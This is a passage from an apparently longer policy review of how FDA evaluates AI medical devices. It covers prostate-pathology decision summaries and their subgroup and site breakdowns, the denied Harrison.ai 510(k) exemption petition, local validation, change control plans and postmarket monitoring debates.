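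The study shows that the gaps exist but cannot fully separate their causes. In TCGA, the share of patients with African ancestry varies greatly between hospitals, so a gap by race can partly reflect how hospitals differ in staining and scanning. It can also reflect differences in tumor biology or the small number of Black patients in the training data. A developer would need Black and White patients from the same laboratories to distinguish these explanations.

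In 2025 a Harvard Medical School team led by Kun-Hsing Yu reported significant differences by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks it tested across 20 cancer types. The team's training method, FAIR-Path, trains a model to put more weight on differences between cancers and less on differences between demographic groups. The team reported that FAIR-Path removed about 88% of the disparities and reduced gaps by about 91% in 15 independent cohorts. The result in independent cohorts matters because corrections for chest X-ray models often stopped working at new hospitals. FAIR-Path is a research method, so a manufacturer that adopted it would still need to test the finished product in each group.

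*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) examines whether a model that identifies where a cancer started from the text of the pathology report also contains racial information. Removing the features that overlapped with a second model trained to predict race changed the F1 score, a combined accuracy measure, by at most 1.1 percentage points for White, Black and Asian patients. The change varied more in smaller groups, which had too few patients for a precise estimate.

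### Three products authorized by FDA

FDA's decision summaries for pathology products are much more detailed than the manufacturer-written summaries for most radiology software. For laboratory tests, the agency generally publishes its own account of the evidence. For Galen Second Read, for example, the 510(k) summary that FDA posts is 11 pages long, and the agency's decision summary is 26. The consultancy Innolitics republishes the text of three decision summaries for products that analyze prostate biopsies, in *Paige Prostate*, *Galen™ Second Read™* and *ArteraAI Prostate*.

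| | Paige Prostate (September 2021) | Galen Second Read (January 2025) | ArteraAI Prostate (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Marks the most suspicious spot on a slide | Flags possible cancer in biopsies first diagnosed as benign | Estimates ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer |
| Training data | 33,543 slides from one US site | 1,312 slides: 77% from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 18% from the US | 10,009 patients from 11 trials and other studies |
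| Standalone test | 728 slides | 347 cases | 886 patients |
| Reader study | 527 slides, 16 pathologists | 772 cases, 12 pathologists | None described |
| Test sites | The training site, plus 217 others (standalone) or 156 others (readers) | Three (standalone); four (readers) | Three |
| Countries | US and others | US and others in the precision study | US |
| Scanner | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner |
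| Demographics include | Race | Age | Age and race |
| Result breakdowns include | Training site against other sites; pathologists' specialty | Slides against whole cases; scanner | Black against other patients; treatment |

In its standalone test, Paige Prostate had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 94.0%. FDA's summary also reports separate results for slides prepared at the training site and slides prepared elsewhere. Sensitivity was almost the same for the two groups (94.1% and 94.9%), but specificity was 96.7% on training-site slides and 91.9% on external slides. The program wrongly flagged 6 of 183 benign slides from the training site and 19 of 234 from other sites, so its false-alarm rate was about two and a half times as high on external slides. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in specificity runs from about 0 to 9 percentage points. The summary attributes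 the false alarms to pen marks, blurred areas where tissue was unevenly thick, and other artifacts.

This test was less varied than one would expect from 217 outside sites. Those sites supplied 409 slides, on average fewer than two each, which is too few to calculate a result for any one site. The slides came from cases that the outside hospitals had sent to the training site for an expert opinion, so they may not be typical of those hospitals' work. The training site also supplied the reference diagnoses, and one scanner digitized every slide. The test therefore measured how the program handled other laboratories' tissue preparation, but not their scanning.

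The summary reports the patients' race but not accuracy by race. The standalone test included 26 Black men with cancer, so even if the program had found all 26 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would have been 87% to 100%. The summary also gives no separate sensitivity for tumors of half a millimeter or less, although they made up nearly half of the cancer slides. The labeling that buyers receive may include more of these breakdowns.

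In the reader study, pathologists' average sensitivity rose from 89.5% without the program to 96.8% with it. Most of the extra detections were changes from "no cancer" to "defer for more information" rather than to "cancer", and the study counted both as detections. The average gain was 8.0 percentage points for the 14 general pathologists and 2.9 for the two prostate specialists. FDA expected a substantially smaller benefit per patient, because a typical patient has 12 to 14 biopsy samples and cancer often appears in several of them.

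Galen Second Read correctly cleared 91.6% of benign slides but only 46.9% of benign cases. Each patient's case had about 17 slides, and one flagged slide is enough to send the case back to a pathologist. A laboratory that planned its staffing from the slide figure would greatly underestimate the extra work.

In the reader study, pathologists' sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9% with the program, and their specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. Review with the program found 36.3% of the cancers that the first reading had missed. In the standalone study, the program flagged 80.8% of the cancer cases. Pathologists may have dismissed many correct flags, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different cases.

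The summary's table of development data has a "Race" column that lists regions of the world. Region is a poor substitute for race, since a slide from an American laboratory could come from a patient of any background. The regulation mentions patient demographics only as an example of the variation that training data must represent, and Galen's developers documented variation in region and scanner. Their training slides came from five scanner models, although FDA cleared the product for use with only one.

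The special controls for ArteraAI Prostate's device type are stricter about subgroups than those for the other two products. The clinical data "must also include sub-group analysis of relevant population groups", and the test data must be independent of the development data. The controls do not specify the groups or set a minimum number of patients.

In the main test, an estimated 28.1% of men in the program's high-risk category developed metastases within ten years, compared with 6.6% in the intermediate category and 3.3% in the low category. The summary gives these results separately for Black men and everyone else.

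| Category | Black men | Estimated ten-year risk (95% interval) | Other men | Estimated ten-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 35.6% (1.6% to 77.2%) | 134 | 27.4% (18.6% to 36.9%) |
| Intermediate | 26 | 8.7% (1.4% to 24.8%) | 188 | 6.3% (3.2% to 10.8%) |
| Low | 36 | 9.0% (1.3% to 26.3%) | 492 | 2.9% (1.5% to 5.2%) |

Black men in the low category had about three times the estimated risk of other men in that category, and about the same risk as Black men in the intermediate category. If this pattern is real, the program would falsely reassure some Black men, which could influence a decision to delay treatment. But only two Black men in each of the three categories developed metastases, so the data are also consistent with equal risk. Six events are too few to support FDA's conclusion that the categories are validated in both groups. FDA also advises users to take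 the small number of African American patients into account.

To settle the question by estimating a true risk of 3% with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, a study would need about 124 Black men in the low category, all followed for ten years. The test included 36, and some were followed for less than ten years.

Estimated risk in the intermediate category also differed by treatment, at 2.1% for men on active surveillance (regular monitoring instead of immediate treatment) and 13.6% for men who had radiation. Both intervals are wide, and doctors tend to recommend treatment for more serious disease, so the difference does not prove that the program is wrong. The summary gives the number of patients from each of the three sites but no results by site.

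### Consistency between sites

For its required precision study, Paige tested 71 slides on three scanners at different locations within its training site. It was correct on all three scans for every cancer slide, but for only 30 of the 36 benign slides. Galen's precision study took place at four sites, two of them outside the United States. Galen was correct on all three scanners for 37 of 39 cancer slides and 31 of 38 benign slides.

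Artera's study shows most clearly how changing laboratories can affect results. Three American laboratories each scanned the same 52 samples five times a day for five days, using the same scanner model. According to Innolitics, 45 samples had the same risk category in every reported result, and seven changed category at least once. Six of the seven had scores close to a cutoff. For three samples, the third laboratory never obtained the category that was most common overall, so the patient's risk category would have depended on which laboratory scanned the slide.

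All three companies tested these products on a single scanner model, so their results provide no evidence about other scanners. FDA has approved a plan that allows Artera to add other FDA-cleared scanners after testing each one against criteria set in advance. A laboratory with a newly added scanner should ask for the results of that test, because the 886-patient study used only the original scanner model.

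## Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells software for reading chest X-rays and head CT scans, asked FDA to let experienced manufacturers launch certain radiology products without premarket review if they monitored the products in use. FDA refused on April 1, 2026. The change would have removed the outside check of results by site and subgroup before patients depend on a product.

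### What the petition asked for

According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the consultancy Rubrum Advising filed the petition for Harrison.ai on October 21. It covered software for detection, diagnosis, combined detection and diagnosis, and triage. Under the terms published in the Federal Register, a company with one cleared triage product could release more triage products without a 510(k). A company with a cleared product of any of the other three types could release more products of all three without one. A company with a cleared program for finding lung nodules on X-rays could therefore have sold one that judges breast lesions on ultrasound, with no submission to FDA.

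The existing special controls on testing and labeling would have stayed in force. Manufacturers would also have had to have a monitoring plan, let hospitals export results, include instructions for use in the software, and sell only to sites that train their users. But FDA would normally have seen the test results only by inspecting the company, and without a 510(k) submission there would have been no 510(k) summary. According to Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the affected product codes accounted for about 15% of the clearances on FDA's AI list.

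FDA can exempt a class II device type if it decides that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. It generally considers four factors:

- whether the device has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks;
- whether the characteristics it needs to work safely are well established;
- whether users would readily detect a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or the change would not materially raise the risk of injury or misdiagnosis;
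- whether changes would be unlikely to put the device in a different class.

The law also sets a deadline. If FDA had not responded within 180 days of receiving the petition, Harrison.ai would have won by default.

### The case for fewer submissions

Harrison.ai argues that American patients have access to fewer AI tools than patients in Europe, Asia and Australia because each new capability can require another submission. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the denial, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It argues that a program checking a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings could help most where X-rays taken at night wait hours to be read. Manufacturers instead limit their products to a few findings for the American market.

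Reader studies account for much of the cost. American College of Radiology staff explained to members that FDA commonly recommends these studies for detection and diagnosis software, but the regulations do not specify that design, so an exempt manufacturer could have chosen a cheaper one.

The American Hospital Association made a related argument in a letter about monitoring rather than the petition. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) objects that companies must file several applications for one technology and that they pass the fees on to hospitals. It suggests that detailed monitoring plans could let FDA clear more uses under fewer applications.

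Europe's longer list of medical AI products does not show that American patients are missing tools that work, because it partly reflects lighter checks. Many CE-marked products have no published evidence, and manufacturers certified some of the older ones themselves. The shortage of radiologists is a better argument for earlier release, since delaying a good tool does harm. But if a hospital has no one to read X-rays at night, no one will be there to catch the software's mistakes.

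### The radiology societies' objections

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It argued that AI failures can go unnoticed because a missed finding or a scan wrongly placed in the queue does not look like a malfunction. It also argued that clearance of one product does not show that the developer's next product will work, because performance depends on the training data, patients, type of scan and disease. For example, a good mammography program is little evidence that its developer can build a good program for detecting lung nodules. RSNA added that systems for monitoring AI after release are too underdeveloped to replace review before release.

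The American College of Radiology (2026) reported its members' objections to the petition and listed ten recommendations in case FDA granted a modified version, but did not ask FDA to reject it outright. Members worried that the exemption would move the work of assuring safety to hospitals and practices, which receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI. Large institutions might absorb the cost, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. The college also warned that a company could seek clearance for a simple product just to obtain the exemption for a harder one.

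Several of the college's conditions would have kept some evidence on sites and subgroups. It wanted a public model card to replace the summary that would be lost, an earlier clearance in a similar type of imaging, and sales only to sites that join an independent national registry reporting performance by patient and technical subgroup. The college runs such a registry and named it as an example, so it has an interest in that last condition. On reader studies, its position was closer to Harrison.ai's. It suggested that FDA could rely on standalone accuracy instead if only people qualified to read images unaided use the product.

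Dropping reader studies could improve the evidence on subgroups. A standalone test needs no panel of radiologists, so a company could spend the savings on more cases from small subgroups. Companies would do this only if FDA asked for the larger test in exchange, and the test would not show whether radiologists act on correct alerts.

### Why FDA said no

Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposing the exemption. In its 16-page response, FDA challenged the petition's central assumption, that a company with one clearance has shown it can develop the next product properly. FDA said a clearance may not even show that the manufacturer has experience with the processes used to develop the cleared device. Detecting a lesion also requires different tests from scoring one that a radiologist has already marked,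 so experience with one may not carry over to the other.

FDA drew evidence from its own files on every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put all of them on hold before clearing them, stopping the review until the manufacturer supplied more information. In each case the reasons included deficiencies in performance testing methods or results, even though many of the manufacturers already had an authorized product of this kind.

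Harrison.ai takes the same figure as a sign that FDA is asking for the wrong evidence, because a standard that every applicant fails at first may be badly designed or badly explained. It also describes the testing deficiencies as the reason "in most cases", whereas Carey, describing the letter, reports them in every case.

The count alone does not show which reading is right. It includes only products that FDA eventually cleared, and FDA also puts many submissions for other kinds of device on hold. A missing confidence interval and a device that fails in older women would both count as deficiencies. Neither Carey's account nor Harrison.ai's reply reports how often a hold led a company to change its threshold, narrow the intended patients or withdraw a claim, which would help. The figure does undermine the petition's argument, though, because companies with prior clearance did not reliably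 send FDA submissions it could accept as filed.

FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice harmful changes. In screening mammography, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy, and may learn that the software was wrong only after a misdiagnosis. The petition would also have let each manufacturer judge whether its monitoring plan matched the device's risk, with no way for FDA to evaluate the plan. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it. Harrison.ai had argued that FDA already had the authority to grant the exemption.

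### The case for testing at every hospital

A stronger argument for later evidence, which does not depend on trusting the manufacturer, is that no premarket study can include every hospital, and a hospital's patients, scanners and staff change after the study ends. In the earlier example of pooled AUCs, even testing at 30 hospitals left a wide range of possible results at the next one. A particular hospital has to test the device on site to find out where it falls in that range, and the result may no longer hold after it buys a new scanner.

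FDA partly accepts this. When the agency asked for advice on monitoring in 2025, it noted that the usual tests give a baseline but are not designed to predict behavior in changing clinical settings, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025). RSNA opposed the petition but wrote that many radiology practices find AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients.

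The best-known comparison of a product in use with its developer's earlier results is a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into an electronic record system and had not been reviewed by FDA. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, while the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The result is old, but it shows that a local test can find much worse performance than the developer reported.

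Youssef and colleagues, whose proposal for recurring local validation appears earlier, would have every hospital do this. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes that health systems periodically revalidate only devices with objective concerns about the consistency of their output. Health systems would do this without seeing the device's code, and the manufacturer would not see patient data. Devices whose programming makes their output unpredictable would also need continuing performance monitoring. The institute presents these measures as an addition to premarket evaluation, so its argument supports monitoring but not Harrison.ai's exemption.

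### What local testing would miss

Michigan's test included more than 2,500 cases of sepsis. Most hospitals have far fewer cases of any one disease, and the American Hospital Association told FDA that rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI at all. For that reason, many of them have not adopted it. If local testing became the main safeguard, the hospitals least able to test would have the weakest protection or go without AI tools.

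The shortage of cases is much worse within subgroups. Suppose a practice reads 10,000 screening mammograms a year and finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, or 60 cancers a year. Six of those are in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points in that group would require 139 cancers, which would take about 23 years to collect. If the device's true sensitivity in the group were 70% instead of 90%, it would miss roughly one extra cancer a year, which the practice could not distinguish from chance.

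Pooling data from a hundred such practices would provide enough cases, with 600 cancers in the group in one year. But during that year a device with 70% sensitivity would miss 180 of them, while one with 90% sensitivity would miss 60. Radiologists would catch some of the missed cancers, but some would be found only at the next screening round. A test on archived mammograms could find the same gap in sensitivity before any woman's diagnosis depended on the device. For subgroups with enough archived cases, this is a strong reason to require the evidence before release.

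Ordinary error reports will not fill the gap either. Manufacturers and hospitals report problems to a federal database that has categories for malfunction, injury and death. But the American College of Radiology pointed out that a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes the correct finding in the radiology report, without reporting the error.

Local tests are better at finding large faults that affect most patients, such as a threshold that does not suit a hospital's scanners. A practice with 60 cancers a year could notice within months that its device was catching only half of them, if it checked the device's output against biopsies.

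### Updates under a change control plan

FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to achieve some of what Harrison.ai wanted. In a PCCP, a manufacturer describes its planned changes in the original submission, along with how it will test them and what result will count as success. If FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. Artera, for example, has permission to add scanners to its prostate software under such a plan.

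Congress authorized predetermined change control plans in 2022, and FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in August 2025. FDA staff say a change should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, be specific and verifiable, and keep the device within its intended use. The plan should also specify whether an update will go to every customer or only to some sites. In 2024, 28 of 168 newly authorized AI-enabled devices had a plan, 15 of them in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

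Harrison.ai considers the plans inadequate because of the limit on intended use. A company could retrain its nodule detector under a plan, but it would generally need a new submission to have the software also detect rib fractures. RSNA, by contrast, wants FDA to make the plans mandatory and stronger, because a model that stays fixed while patients and scanners change can become less safe.

The law does not specifically require a manufacturer to retest an update by subgroup. The device must remain safe and effective, and FDA may set performance requirements for the changes, according to the Congressional Research Service. The guidance is more helpful but is not binding. The December 2024 version, in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), expected the testing protocol to keep the device safe and effective across its intended populations. A plan can also cover an improvement for one subpopulation,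 according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, so a company could use one to fix a weakness in that group. In practice, the amount of subgroup testing depends on the plan FDA agreed to.

One manufacturer, IMVARIA, has published the results of such a retest. Its product Fibresolve reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on the same 300 patients, from two American centers, whose data were used in the original premarket test. The research team included IMVARIA staff.

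| Patients | Sensitivity, version 1 | Sensitivity, version 2 | Specificity, version 1 | Specificity, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 41.0% | 44.6% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with thin-slice diagnostic scans | 55.0% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Of the 300 patients, 83 had the disease, so the gain in sensitivity amounts to three more patients found. Under the plan, version 2 was acceptable if the data ruled out a fall of more than 10 percentage points, and it easily met that criterion.

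The subgroup results are much less informative. The protocol called for checking that the new version was no worse in subgroups, but the team describes its subgroup analyses as exploratory and meant only to catch gross inconsistencies. About 43 of the 300 patients were not White. If the disease was as common among them as in everyone else, only about 12 had it. In patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found 11.8% of cases, so the update did not improve detection in the group with the mildest disease.

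Testing both versions on the same patients compares them efficiently, because differences between patients cancel out. It cannot show how either version performs at a third hospital, or whether patients have changed since the data were collected between 2005 and 2018. If IMVARIA keeps choosing updates that score well on these 300 patients, the scores will also become too optimistic. FDA raises this risk in its draft, where it asks developers to account for repeated testing. There are still few published comparisons, by site or patient group, between FDA-authorized products' premarket results and their results on new patients.

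European law is moving in a similar direction. Under the AI Act, changes that the manufacturer defined in advance do not need a new conformity assessment, but the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's proposed device reform would add change control plans to the MDR. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that these plans help only with changes a company can foresee when it applies.

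### Who should do the monitoring

In September 2025 FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its questions covered performance measures, sources of data, what should trigger a closer look, and how clinicians interact with the product (Yoo and Bailey, 2025, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). FDA did not propose a new rule in the request.

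More than 100 comments arrived by the December deadline, and MedTech Dive found sharp disagreement over who should do the monitoring. Device makers opposed universal requirements and wanted FDA to rely on the quality-system rules they already follow. Hospitals and surgeons supported monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. Patients asked for disclosure when AI affects their care, notice of updates, and testing in diverse populations.

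A locked model, which does not change by itself, can still lose accuracy when a hospital's scanners or patients change. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance encourages manufacturers to plan for this. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that a locked model may not need monitoring after release.

Hospitals are right that a manufacturer can compare sites in a way no single customer can. But the manufacturer usually doesn't know which patients turned out to have the disease, because the hospital keeps the biopsy results and follow-up records. The two have to work together to measure sensitivity after release, whoever is legally responsible.

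Under section 522 of the federal device law, FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on the market, though by 2020 it had never done so for radiology detection software. Paragon Health Institute cites former FDA commissioner Robert Califf's view that the agency cannot oversee AI after release on its own.

In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that FDA identify the legal changes it would need to oversee AI-enabled devices. Congress then ordered FDA to report on any new powers it would need to monitor the performance and safety of these devices after deployment. The report was due within 90 days of FDA's 2026 funding becoming law in November 2025, which put the deadline in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service described the order in its June 2026 briefing but included no findings from FDA.

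The same disagreement has carried over to generative AI. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes several ways to match monitoring to a device's risk. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups argued in their comments that developers should be accountable for these products' safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate them.
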